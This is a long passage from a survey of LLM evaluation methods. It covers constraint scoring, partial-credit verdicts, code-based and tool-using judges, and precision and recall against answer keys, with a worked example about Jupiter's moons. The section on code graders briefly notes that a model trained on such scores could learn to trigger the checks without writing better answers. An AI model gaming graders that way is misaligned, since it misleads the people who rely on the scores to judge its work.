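The share of constraints met and the share of answers that meet every constraint (the all-met rate) can diverge as constraints are added. If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all ten in only about 60% of answers (0.95¹⁰). If the failures are not independent, the all-met rate can be anywhere from 50%, when half of the answers fail exactly one constraint and the rest fail none, to 95%, when the same 5% of answers fail all ten.

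The share also depends on how finely the designer splits the constraints. The constraint on order could become three: Io before Europa, Europa before Ganymede, and Ganymede before Callisto. Answer A would then meet five of six constraints, and its share would rise from 0.75 to 0.83 although the text is the same. Its all-met score would still be 0. All-met scoring suits cases where one failure ruins the answer, such as a data file that another program has to read. The share is more useful for finding out what a model does badly, especially when broken down by type of constraint.

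Some evaluators let one constraint override the others, a rule known as a gate. In *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, an answer in the wrong language scores zero whatever else it gets right.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Leading models now score close to 100% on IFEval, according to Xu and colleagues, so researchers have built harder tests. ComplexIF has 1,245 tasks with constraints that programs can check. Each task is a conversation in which the user makes four to ten requests and states one to three constraints along the way. The final answer must obey every constraint. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this on 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

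Conversation length had no detectable effect on success rates, but the number of constraints had a large one. Most models succeeded about a third as often with three constraints as with one, whether their rate with one was 16% or 41%. The drop would be larger if the constraints were independent. A model that meets single constraints 41% of the time would then meet all three 0.41³ = 7% of the time, rather than about 14%. Task selection may explain part of the difference, because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, which probably removed the hardest combinations of three.

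ComplexIF also has 1,471 tasks with constraints such as tone and audience, mostly graded by LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these, but it also wrote the tasks, supplied the solutions that qualified them for inclusion, and served as one of the three judges, so its lead is hard to interpret.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores depend on how much of the answer each constraint covers. In its structured tasks, a model writes a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For example, the section on the history of ice hockey championships must be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on these tasks. It averaged only 0.71 on two sets of tasks that had far fewer constraints but applied each one to the whole answer, and no model exceeded 0.85 on either of those sets.

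Those figures are weighted shares of constraints met, and some tasks have up to 80 constraints. A model with a 0.96 chance of meeting each constraint would meet all of 30 independent constraints only 29% of the time. The benchmark's LLM judge also makes mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human graders. Neither *LIFT* nor *ComplexIF* covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

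### Hard cases

Programs can count different numbers of words in the same answer because they define a word differently. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) prints grading programs written by language models. One, by GPT-5.5, counts only strings that begin with a letter, so it ignores numbers. Another, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits "3,122" at the comma and counts two words. If an answer has 150 words separated by spaces, including all eight figures from the moon key but no other numbers, hyphens or apostrophes, the first program counts 142 words and the second 158. Answer A, with seven figures, is too long by either method, but the result in a closer case would depend on the program, so the rubric should specify how to count words.

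If the limit is 150 words, a strict check gives a 151-word answer 0. A tolerance of ten words would only move the cutoff to 160, and a 161-word answer would then fail by one word. It seems better to keep the strict verdict and record the word count next to it, so that readers can tell a 151-word answer from a 400-word one. If the question asks for "about 150 words", the designer has to choose an acceptable range before grading starts.

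A conditional constraint is hard to score when its condition doesn't hold. Suppose the moon question had a fifth constraint that if the answer names a moon's discoverer, it must give the year of discovery. If Answer A names no discoverer, the share of constraints it meets is 4/5 if the grader counts this one as met, 3/5 if the grader counts it as failed, and 3/4 if the grader leaves it out. Leaving it out seems fairest, since the answer neither gains nor loses. Under all-met scoring, leaving the constraint out gives the same result as counting it as met.

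Graders don't always handle this well. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a request to recommend a college, with a criterion that any factual claims about the college be accurate. Neither of two answers named a college, yet the judge gave both the point. Claude Sonnet 4.6's program in *ExecRubrics* has the opposite fault. It awards up to four points for handling a harmful request properly but only one if the request is harmless, so an answer to a harmless question can't get full marks. This distorts comparisons across questions, though not between answers to the same question.

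Some constraints depend on others. If an answer to the hotel instruction has ten perfect reviews but no summary, it fails three of the eight questions (whether there is a summary, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the sentiment). It scores 5/8, while an answer whose only fault is a three-sentence summary scores 7/8. The designer may want a missing summary to lower the score that much. If not, the grader can skip the two dependent questions, which raises the first answer's score to 5/6.

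Constraints can also conflict. Zhou and colleagues removed such combinations from IFEval, and give the example of a prompt that asks for five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. Xu and colleagues marked six constraints that can't be combined with any other, such as an instruction to pick one of four options and give no explanation. They also required that a strong model solve each task, which catches other conflicts. A designer with a single question can check for conflicts by writing one answer that meets every constraint. If nobody can write one, you can't infer much about the model from its failure.

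### Two verdicts or three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried a third verdict, "partially satisfied", for near misses in long reports from AI research tools, which search the web and write up what they find. The benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. For each prompt, one person drafted the criteria, a second worked through them with the first, and a third made a final review. The criteria cover explicit and implied requirements, synthesis, references, clarity and instruction following, so they go well beyond constraints.

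Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. The score is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the sum of the positive weights:

S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Here m is 1 for "satisfied", 0.5 for "partially satisfied" and 0 for "not satisfied". Suppose a report satisfies a criterion worth 5, partially satisfies one worth 3, and fully commits a fault worth −2. Its score is (5 + 1.5 − 2)/8 = 0.56.

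For the two-verdict version, Sharma and colleagues merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", which gives the same report a score of (5 − 2)/8 = 0.38. Faults that the judge considered partly present also no longer lower the score. Google's tool scored highest with both versions, at 0.68 with three verdicts and 0.62 with two. OpenAI's scored 0.66 and 0.60, and Perplexity's 0.57 and 0.49. Failures to meet implied requirements or to connect information from different sources made up 45% to 50% of all failures.

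Nine people also graded the reports, 303 in all. Between people and each of three LLM judges, macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. But merging two verdicts raises agreement even if nobody changes their mind, as a constructed example with 100 criteria shows:

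| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: satisfied** | 51 | 5 | 6 |
| **Person: partial** | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| **Person: not satisfied** | 6 | 4 | 16 |

The F1 scores for the three verdicts are 0.82, 0.25 and 0.62, so macro F1 is 0.56. Merging "partial" and "not satisfied" turns the eight disagreements between them into agreements. The F1 scores become 0.82 and 0.71, and macro F1 rises to 0.77. This is close to the change reported for one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose macro F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.76 on the reports from Google's tool.

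Part of the rise comes from chance. Two graders who give verdicts at random, in the same proportions as each other, have an expected macro F1 of about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. Correcting for chance as kappa does changes Gemini's figures to 0.35 and 0.52. The remaining difference suggests that graders agree more easily on whether a report fully satisfies a criterion than on how far it falls short. But the two-verdict figures come from merging verdicts, so the whole gap could arise without any better grading. A fair test would have people and judges grade again with only two options, because some "partial" verdicts might then become "satisfied".

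The tests of wording are more informative because their results are directly comparable. Adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points with two possible verdicts and by 3 to 4 points with three. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifications and further examples lowered macro F1 by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansions changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge may have correctly applied criteria that differed from those the human graders used.

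### Turning criteria into code

Programs are fast and consistent, and researchers have tried using them to check more than length and format. Dhole and colleagues had three language models translate general criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and cogency, into Python programs. A model writes each program once, and the program can then grade any number of answers without an LLM judge. The fastest set took 0.009 seconds per comparison, 192 times faster than an open LLM judge applying the written criteria.

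The test was to pick the better of two answers. The collections were HealthBench, ArgQuality (arguments) and HelpSteer (general requests), and the table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64 | 90 | 79 |
| Open LLM judge, written criteria | 52 | 76 | 62 |
| Best of nine sets of programs | 53 | 91 | 75 |
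| Worst of nine sets of programs | 40 | 67 | 58 |

On HealthBench, neither the programs nor the written criteria did much better than guessing. On the other two collections, the best programs beat the judge, but picking the best of nine after seeing the results overestimates how well the method works. The judge was also easy to improve. On ArgQuality, a smaller model from the same family reached 90% when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10, but 65% when it gave yes-or-no verdicts, which are too coarse to separate similar answers well. Part of the gap came from ties, which count as errors and occurred in 17 of the 94 pairs.

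Turning a constraint into a program can lose part of its meaning. GPT-5.5's check for cogency looks for words that signal a conclusion, such as "so", and words that signal a reason, such as "as", but it also matches those letters inside other words. It therefore finds both a conclusion (in "also") and a reason (in "has") in the sentence "Io also has volcanoes". Searching for whole words would fix that mistake, but the check could still reject a cogent argument that uses none of the listed words or accept a bad one that uses them all.

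Claude Sonnet 4.6's program for health answers looks for contradictions by searching for pairs such as "can" and "cannot", or "should" and "should not". Because "should not" contains "should", the program counts a single sensible warning as a contradiction. It does the same with advice that you can take one medicine but cannot take another. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to trigger the checks without writing better answers.

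### Judges that run programs

A judge that can run code can check some criteria with a program and others by reading the answer. In Liu and Wang's system, a small language model receives an answer and a list of criteria and identifies which ones need a program. It writes and runs code to count words, search for forbidden terms or do arithmetic. It then combines the results with its own judgment of criteria such as relevance. It can run up to three programs per answer, so it can correct code that crashes.

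The request to recommend a college, which also required the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times, shows the advantage of counting with a program. One answer had 16 and the other 13. A rival judge that only reads preferred the answer with 13 in all six comparisons. It marked only that answer as meeting the requirement when the answers were in one order, and neither when they were in the other. Liu and Wang's judge counted the letters with a program and preferred the correct answer in all six runs. An answer's claim to have met a limit might also sway a judge that only reads, but it can't change a program's count.

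The better version of Liu and Wang's system chose correctly on 83.3% of answer pairs for IFEval prompts and 75.9% of pairs from IFBench, a later benchmark of the same type. The best judge without tools in their comparison scored 70.8% and 65.9%. Being able to run programs doesn't explain the whole difference, because the same small model could already do so before training and scored only 70.7% and 61.9%. The judge also has to learn when to run a program and how to use the result.

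The judge's programs sometimes fail. A larger model produced the training examples and could write only one program per answer, and 29% of its programs crashed or ran out of time. Under Liu and Wang's rules, a required property counts as not satisfied if there isn't enough evidence for it, so a bug in the judge's code can cause an answer that obeyed the constraint to fail.

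## Scoring facts as a ratio against a structured answer key

Constraint checks can't catch invented figures. For that, a grader has to compare the answer with the key, one entry at a time.

### From the key to the score

The designer first builds the key from a table, a database or a set of short answers. For each entry, the grader looks for the place where the answer addresses it and records a match, a mismatch or an absence. Fact recall divides the matches by the number of entries in the key. Fact precision divides by what the answer states instead:

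precision = correct factual statements / all factual statements in the answer

Many evaluators combine the two in the F1 score, which lies closer to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If only the figures for the moons count as factual statements, the two example answers score as follows:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries right | 6 | 4 |
| Entries wrong | 1 | 0 |
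| Entries missing | 1 | 4 |
| Recall | 6/8 = 0.75 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Precision | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Recall puts Answer A ahead because it covers more of the key, and precision puts Answer B ahead because it makes no mistakes. F1 favours Answer A, but only because it gives the two ratios equal weight. The general formula is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

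where a larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 2, Answer A leads by 0.77 to 0.56. With β = 0.5, both answers score exactly 0.83, and any smaller β puts Answer B ahead. The formula can't settle which answer is better until someone decides how much a missing fact matters compared with a false one.

Recall alone does not distinguish a wrong fact from a missing one. If Answer A had left out Europa's diameter instead of getting it wrong, its recall would still be 0.75, but its precision would rise to 1. A twelve-year-old using the answer for a school project is worse off with the wrong figure, 3,212 km, than with none, so it makes sense to report the number of contradictions as well as the ratios.

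The score also depends on the size of the unit being counted. *Web2BigTable* (2026) describes three scores used in *WideSearch*, a benchmark in which models search the web and fill in a table. One counts correct cells, one counts correct rows, and one requires the whole table to be correct. Suppose the entry missing from Answer A is Callisto's orbital period. Answer A then has two fully correct rows out of four, for Io and Ganymede. Answer B has none because it gives no orbital periods. Neither answer passes as a whole table.

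The key and the answer need to be split into units of the same size, as *LongRecall* (2025) points out. If the key stores "3,643 km, 1.77 days" as one entry and the grader splits the answer into single figures, neither figure matches the entry. *LongRecall* therefore uses simple rules to split a reference list at its bullets, numbers and colons, so that each item becomes one fact.

A program can compute the key from a database. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, did this with football data, then changed facts such as capitals and players' birth dates in a copy of the database. They asked models 214 matched questions about each version. The key followed the altered tables, so a model that gave a country's real capital was marked wrong. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to look up a cell, but scored 19 points lower on the altered version when it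 had to combine several tables and reason about dates. The key should follow the table when the user has supplied it, but for a question about the real world, such as one about moons, the key should match the facts.

### Deciding whether an entry matches

Small differences in the matching rules can change the score a lot. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, tells its judge to ignore trailing zeros, so 25.7600 matches 25.76. But the judge must reject 0.12 where the key has 0.125, unless the key states a tolerance. Under this rule, an answer that copied NASA's figures for the moons would match only three of the eight entries. Rounding its orbital periods to two decimal places would make three more match, but 7.155 would still fail, because it rounds to 7.16 and the key has 7.15.

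*Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark for filling in tables from the web, allows numbers to differ by 5%. That tolerance accepts all of NASA's figures, but it also accepts Answer A's 3,212 km, which is 2.9% too high. A tolerance of 1% would work better here, since it accepts NASA's figures and "about 3,100 km" but rejects 3,212 km.

No single tolerance suits every entry, because a year that is 1% off is wrong by about two decades. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) requires years and counts to be exact but allows a small tolerance for ratios, percentages and rounded decimals. The researchers fixed these rules before they graded any model, and tested them on the expected answers first. This test can expose faulty rules, since any rule that rejects the key's own answer must be wrong.

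The program in *Ko-WideSearch* strips units before it compares numbers. This is harmless when a column heading fixes the unit. In free prose, if the answer key lists Europa's diameter as 3,122 km, the same program would accept "3,122 miles" and reject "1,940 miles", which is correct. A grader of prose has to convert units before it compares numbers.

A scorer can handle synonyms with a list of accepted names. *WideSearch* (2025) maps variants such as "o3 (high)" to the key's "O3" before it scores a row. For columns that no rule can handle, it gives an LLM judge written criteria for each one. A looser method accepts any answer that contains an accepted name, but *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) shows that this can let false answers through. The expected answer to a question about the court case Rummel v. Estelle is "United States", so the method accepts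 the false answer that the case applies to "the state of Louisiana, United States". *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, pairs each item in the answer with at most one item in the key, so repeating a correct item earns no extra credit. An LLM judge then decides whether the paired items mean the same, so "championship game" can match "title game".

**Ranges.** Sometimes the key needs a range because good sources disagree. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the boiling point of triphosgene, for which the key lists 206 °C and allows anything from 203 to 206 °C. Scoring is harder when the answer itself gives a range. "Between 3,000 and 3,200 km" contains Europa's true diameter, but so does "between 1 and 10,000 km", so the rubric has to limit how wide an answer's range may be.

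**Partly right entries.** *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on company filings, labels answers "partial" if they are sound but lack key information, and "incorrect" if they contain errors. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) avoid a partial label because its definition may be subjective and graders may then disagree. They split the text into smaller facts instead, which is usually better for a structured key too.

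A grader can score a hedged statement as usual if it gives a figure, as in "Europa is probably 3,122 km across." "I am not sure of Europa's diameter" gives none, so it counts as an absence. The short-answer test in Cheng and colleagues' suite shows how much such non-answers affect a comparison of models. Its judge labels each answer correct, incorrect, not attempted or, if the judge can't tell, unknown. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 declined 1.9%, so GPT-5 got 64.3% of its attempted questions right and o3 got 58.2%. The share of all questions answered correctly corresponds to recall, and the share of attempted questions corresponds to precision. The two measures again rank the models in opposite orders.

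**Outdated keys.** A key that lists the number of known moons can become outdated, but their diameters hardly change except when measurements improve. Cheng and colleagues restrict their short-answer test to facts that are fixed or tied to a date in the question. For a separate test of web search, three people checked each answer and judged whether it was likely to change within five years. A designer who needs facts that change can put a date in the question and store the same date in the key.

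### True statements that the key leaves out

Statements outside the key don't affect recall, but they can affect precision, depending on how the grader counts them. Suppose Answer A also makes four true statements about volcanoes and ice that aren't in the key. If the grader ignores them, precision is still 6/7, or 0.86. If the grader checks them against an encyclopedia, precision is 10/11, or 0.91. If the grader counts everything that doesn't match the key as an error, precision is 6/11, or 0.55.

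The strictest version is common. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a test of assistants that serve a group of people, defines precision as the number of recovered facts divided by the total number of recovered facts and additional factual points. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) also counts each unmatched claim against precision. This is reasonable if the question asks for a closed set of facts and anything else is padding, but unfair if the question invites explanation, as the one about the moons does. A precision of 0.55 would make almost half of Answer A look false, when only one statement in eleven is.

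*MAD-Fact* (2025) allows for the gap between an incomplete key and a perfect answer by adding a correction factor of at most 1 to its recall formula. This general factor can't show which of the extra statements are true, so someone has to check them against another source.

### Checking claims without a key

Several methods do nothing but check statements against outside sources, so they need no key. FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, splits an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each give one piece of information. A grader then checks whether a chosen source supports each fact:

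FActScore of an answer = supported facts / all facts in the answer

A model's score is the average over the questions it doesn't decline. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version whose estimates were within 2% of the human scores.

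An unsupported fact isn't necessarily false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, only 13 directly conflicted with a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were claims that would probably appear in Wikipedia if they were true, and the rest included opinions, irrelevant remarks and annotators' mistakes.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extends the method to other subjects and uses Google Search as the source. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, then drops claims that seem irrelevant. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted claims nobody can check, such as "I am 1000% better", and that its relevance check sometimes removed claims worth checking. They also found that it split sentences so finely that one fact about a museum became four overlapping claims, all of which counted.

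VeriScore, their alternative, extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, and uses the surrounding sentences to replace pronouns such as "he" or "it" with names. It searches for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it. Three people compared the lists of claims from both methods and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. People also checked 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for most of the rest, so a low score may reflect inconclusive search results as well as errors.

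All these methods start from what the answer contains, so they mainly measure precision. The one-sentence answer "Io is 3,643 km across" would get a perfect FActScore while covering one of the eight entries. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that a model can raise its score by writing less or declining to answer more often.

### Adding recall without a fixed key

SAFE introduced a rough substitute for recall, which VeriScore also uses. If S is the number of supported claims and K is the number that a full answer should have, recall is S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers for that type of question. With K = 6, Answer A has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.92, and Answer B has a recall of 4/6 and an F1 of 0.80. But under VeriScore, an answer with six true statements about Jupiter's storms and none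 about its moons would score 1.00, because the formula counts supported claims regardless of whether they are the facts the answer should include.

K also depends on which models are in the test, so adding a model that makes many claims can lower every other model's recall. Papers also compute K differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, now with GPT-5 as the checker, but sets K to the median number of supported claims rather than of all claims.

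Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace K with a list of facts. Their system retrieves documents about the question, has a language model extract the facts and merges near-duplicates. In effect, it builds an answer key automatically. A judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The system rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance. The weighted recall is

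weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all facts in the list

A fact counts as covered only if a careful reader of the answer alone would be confident that it is true.

Suppose each diameter in the moon key has an importance of 2 and each orbital period an importance of 1, for a total of 12. Answer B, with four correct diameters, scores 8/12, or 0.67, instead of 0.50. Answer A has three correct diameters and three correct periods, so it scores 9/12 and stays at 0.75. Answer A's lead shrinks because Answer B left out only the orbital periods, which count for less.

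Jafari and colleagues tested six small or older models on three collections of questions and conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their own figures support this for two of the collections:

| Collection | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6.3 to 14.1 | 3.0 to 10.9 |
| LongForm (varied requests) | 20.1 to 33.4 | 4.4 to 8.5 |
| LongFact (questions on 38 topics) | 28.6 to 38.6 | 30.3 to 44.4 |

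On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact in the reference list, which gave it the highest recall, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%.

The precision figures for biographies are suspiciously low. GPT-4o mini scored 13.3%, whereas human checkers gave ChatGPT 58.3% in a study by Min and colleagues that used the same 183 people and the same source, Wikipedia. The system probably often failed to retrieve the passages that would have confirmed claims, since most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted. That is more likely than the newer model having written far worse biographies. The same weakness affects recall, because a fact that the system never retrieves can't enter the list. It is therefore worth having experts write the key when they can.

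### Separate verdicts on coverage and contradiction

FACTS Multimodal, the image test in Cheng and colleagues' suite, uses answer keys written by people and doesn't compute precision. For each of about 1,500 questions about pictures, annotators listed the essential facts, which a satisfactory answer needs, and other facts that are relevant but optional. An LLM judge then gives two yes-or-no verdicts. An answer passes on coverage if it includes the essential facts, and on no-contradiction if none of its claims conflict with the listed facts, the picture or common knowledge. It counts as accurate only if it passes both.

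An answer loses nothing by omitting optional facts, but it fails if it gets one wrong. One model's description of a mural of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it placed the artist's signature inside the mural in white, when the name is below it in black. True statements outside the key don't lower the score, as they would under strict precision.

These are the percentages of answers that passed, for four of the 15 models:

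| Model | Coverage | No contradiction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 51.1 | 39.2 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8 | 32.0 | 25.7 |

Grok 4 covers nearly as much as GPT-5 but contradicts the facts about twice as often. A recall score alone would not show this difference. The models are from 2025, so the table is better evidence about the method than about current systems.

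The moon answers would be scored differently under this scheme than under F1. Answer A fails because it contradicts the answer key on Europa's diameter. Answer B has no contradictions, so its result depends on how much coverage is enough. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with people, they converted the share of essential facts covered into a verdict using a threshold of one half, which is exactly the share Answer B covers.

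In that comparison, the judge's macro F1 was 72.3 out of 100 for coverage and 78.2 for no-contradiction. When the judge reported a contradiction, people agreed 63% of the time, and the judge found 78% of the contradictions that people marked. Since one false alarm fails an entire answer, some of the failures in the table are probably the judge's mistakes.

### Criteria drawn from expert answers

In law, the reference is often an expert's prose answer instead of a table. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, turn such answers into keys with a method called DeCE. Experts divide the reference into required information and helpful extras, such as supporting cases. A language model converts the required part into criteria, and recall is the share of these criteria that the answer being scored satisfies. The model also splits that answer into elements and checks each against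 the whole reference, including the extras. Precision is the share of elements that the reference supports. In an example about medical malpractice claims in Minnesota, the answer satisfies three of four criteria and the reference supports four of the answer's six elements, so recall is 0.75 and precision is 0.67.

The collection has 224 questions about US law. Experts reviewed the 979 generated criteria, revised 12%, discarded 0.7% and added another 2%. Models did much worse when they wrote rubrics from the question alone, presumably because here they only had to reformat an expert's decision about what the answer must contain.

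Yu and colleagues then had legal experts grade 100 answers for precision and recall, and combined the two into an F2 score, which gives recall more weight. DeCE's F2 correlated at 0.78 with the experts' F2, compared with 0.35 for an LLM judge that gave one overall mark and 0.11 for ROUGE-L. The comparison favours DeCE because the experts graded with the same two-part scheme, while the other methods were tested against a kind of score they weren't designed to produce. Only one expert graded each answer, so we can't tell how closely two experts would have agreed. Still, recall alone correlated at 0.80, which is high for a judge that uses criteria extracted by a model.

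Precision did less well, at 0.69, and Yu and colleagues give a plausible reason. Lawyers can support the same conclusion with different cases, and no reference lists them all, so a valid case that the expert didn't mention counts as unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall of about 1 and a median precision of about 0.42, but the low precision doesn't mean that more than half of its statements were wrong. The researchers suggest accepting equivalent cases and adding valid ones that recur to the reference. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models, still uses DeCE to evaluate legal answers.

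### The same facts asked alone and together

A missing or wrong entry can mean that the model doesn't know the fact, or that it knows the fact but failed to put it in a long answer. Recall alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but also asking for each fact separately does. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) took five facts on each of 600 topics from Wikipedia. They asked 16 models for each fact in a separate question, and then for all five in one long question. An LLM judge scored both sets of answers against the same key, and agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

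Nearly all the models did better on the short questions. A typical model got the same verdict in its short and long answers for 73% to 78% of the facts, but every model had more facts wrong both times than right both times. Most of the remaining facts were right in the short answer and wrong in the long one.

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. It was 57% after four correct facts in a row and 24% after three errors in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret these patterns as a growing load on the model and as errors causing further errors. Both patterns could have simpler explanations. A model that knows a topic well will produce runs of correct facts even if no answer affects the next. And if the question writer, a language model, tended to put the most obvious fact first, accuracy would fall with position for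 that reason alone. Shuffling the five facts would show whether their order explains the decline.

The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The method is still easy to reuse. If the model behind Answer A gives the correct 3,122 km when asked only for Europa's diameter, the error arose in writing the long answer. If it repeats 3,212 km, it probably has the fact wrong.

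### Judging one entry with a form

Matching against a key also fails when the key is incomplete or out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured how often this happens. Among 141 short answers that people had checked, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a reference answer reduced the false rejections to 19 but let two wrong answers through.

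Their grader, FactForm, trusts the key when an answer matches it and looks for other evidence when it doesn't. A language model first searches Wikipedia, using only the question, and writes a short note of the relevant facts. Because it hasn't seen the answer, it can't pick evidence to suit it. The judge then fills in a form with fixed options, and a program converts the choices into a score between 0 and 1:

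| What the judge finds | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several alternatives, such as "3,122 or 3,212 km" | 0.25 |
| A match with the key | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less specific than the key, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
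| Different from the key, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the judge believes it is correct, is unsure or believes it is wrong |

A false statement about what the question asks multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% of the result plus 10% of the judge's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. This estimate mainly helps to rank answers for which the judge followed the same path through the form.

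Feng and colleagues finalized FactForm's design before testing it on 998 new answers from an existing collection, 400 of which people labelled by looking up the facts. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the collection marks as incorrect were correct, and that 4% of those it marks as correct were incorrect. They measured balanced error, which is the average of the mean score given to wrong answers and the mean shortfall from 1 on correct ones. FactForm had a balanced error of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders, an LLM judge that saw only the key and answered yes or no.

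The gain comes from rejecting fewer correct answers. FactForm's mean shortfall on correct answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for the yes-or-no judge, but it gave wrong answers a higher mean score, 0.073 against 0.027. On answers that the collection marks as correct, the yes-or-no judge did better, with a balanced error of 0.192 against 0.244. It also cost about a quarter as much. The yes-or-no judge seems the better choice for a short, complete and current key such as the one for the moons. FactForm is more attractive for keys that nobody has updated for years.

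With scores between 0 and 1, recall also no longer counts facts. Four entries at 0.6, for example, add up to 2.4, so a report should give the number of full matches too. Feng and colleagues tested only short answers to single questions. To use this form of scoring on a long answer, a grader would first have to find the passage that addresses each entry, and errors in that step would add to the ones they measured.

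## Answer keys with open lists, ordered steps and facts of unequal weight

Most of the answer keys so far are flat lists in which every entry is required and counts the same. That works for the eight figures about Jupiter's moons, but it gives the wrong score to answers to many other questions. If someone asks which traditional dishes use chickpeas, hummus and falafel may be as good an answer as chana masala and socca, yet a key that lists seven dishes as required facts gives either pair 2/7. An answer about how an everyday object reached its modern form can get every stage right and still mislead by putting them in the wrong order. A flat key also deducts as much for omitting a mushroom's Latin name as for omitting that it is poisonous.

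*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) describes how GAMUT, a Meta AI benchmark that measures how complete long answers are, handles open lists, ordered steps and facts of unequal weight. Each question has a structured description of a good answer, which fixed rules turn into a flat list of yes-or-no checks for an LLM judge. The structure helps the person writing the key, but the judge only has to grade the simple checks, because judges grade those more consistently.

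### Five types of item and three tiers

| Type of item | What it describes | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact, such as the name of a dish | One |
| Strict list | A set in which every entry is required, such as a dish's core ingredients | One for each entry |
| Flexible list | A pool of options, of which an answer needs enough but none in particular | One or two for minimum coverage, and more for extra coverage |
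| Process | Steps whose order matters | One for each step, and one or two for the order |
| Relationship | A link or contrast, such as why a lead-based glaze runs during firing | One for the related thing, and one for each aspect of the link |

A list or process can also have a "meta-insight", a pattern that no single entry expresses, and this pattern becomes one check. For example, cooks may use different meats in a dish, but always a red meat.

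Each item belongs to one of three tiers. A correct answer must contain the Answer-Critical items, Valuable items improve the answer, and Context items give helpful background. Checks for required content stay in the item's tier, while checks for optional content drop one tier.

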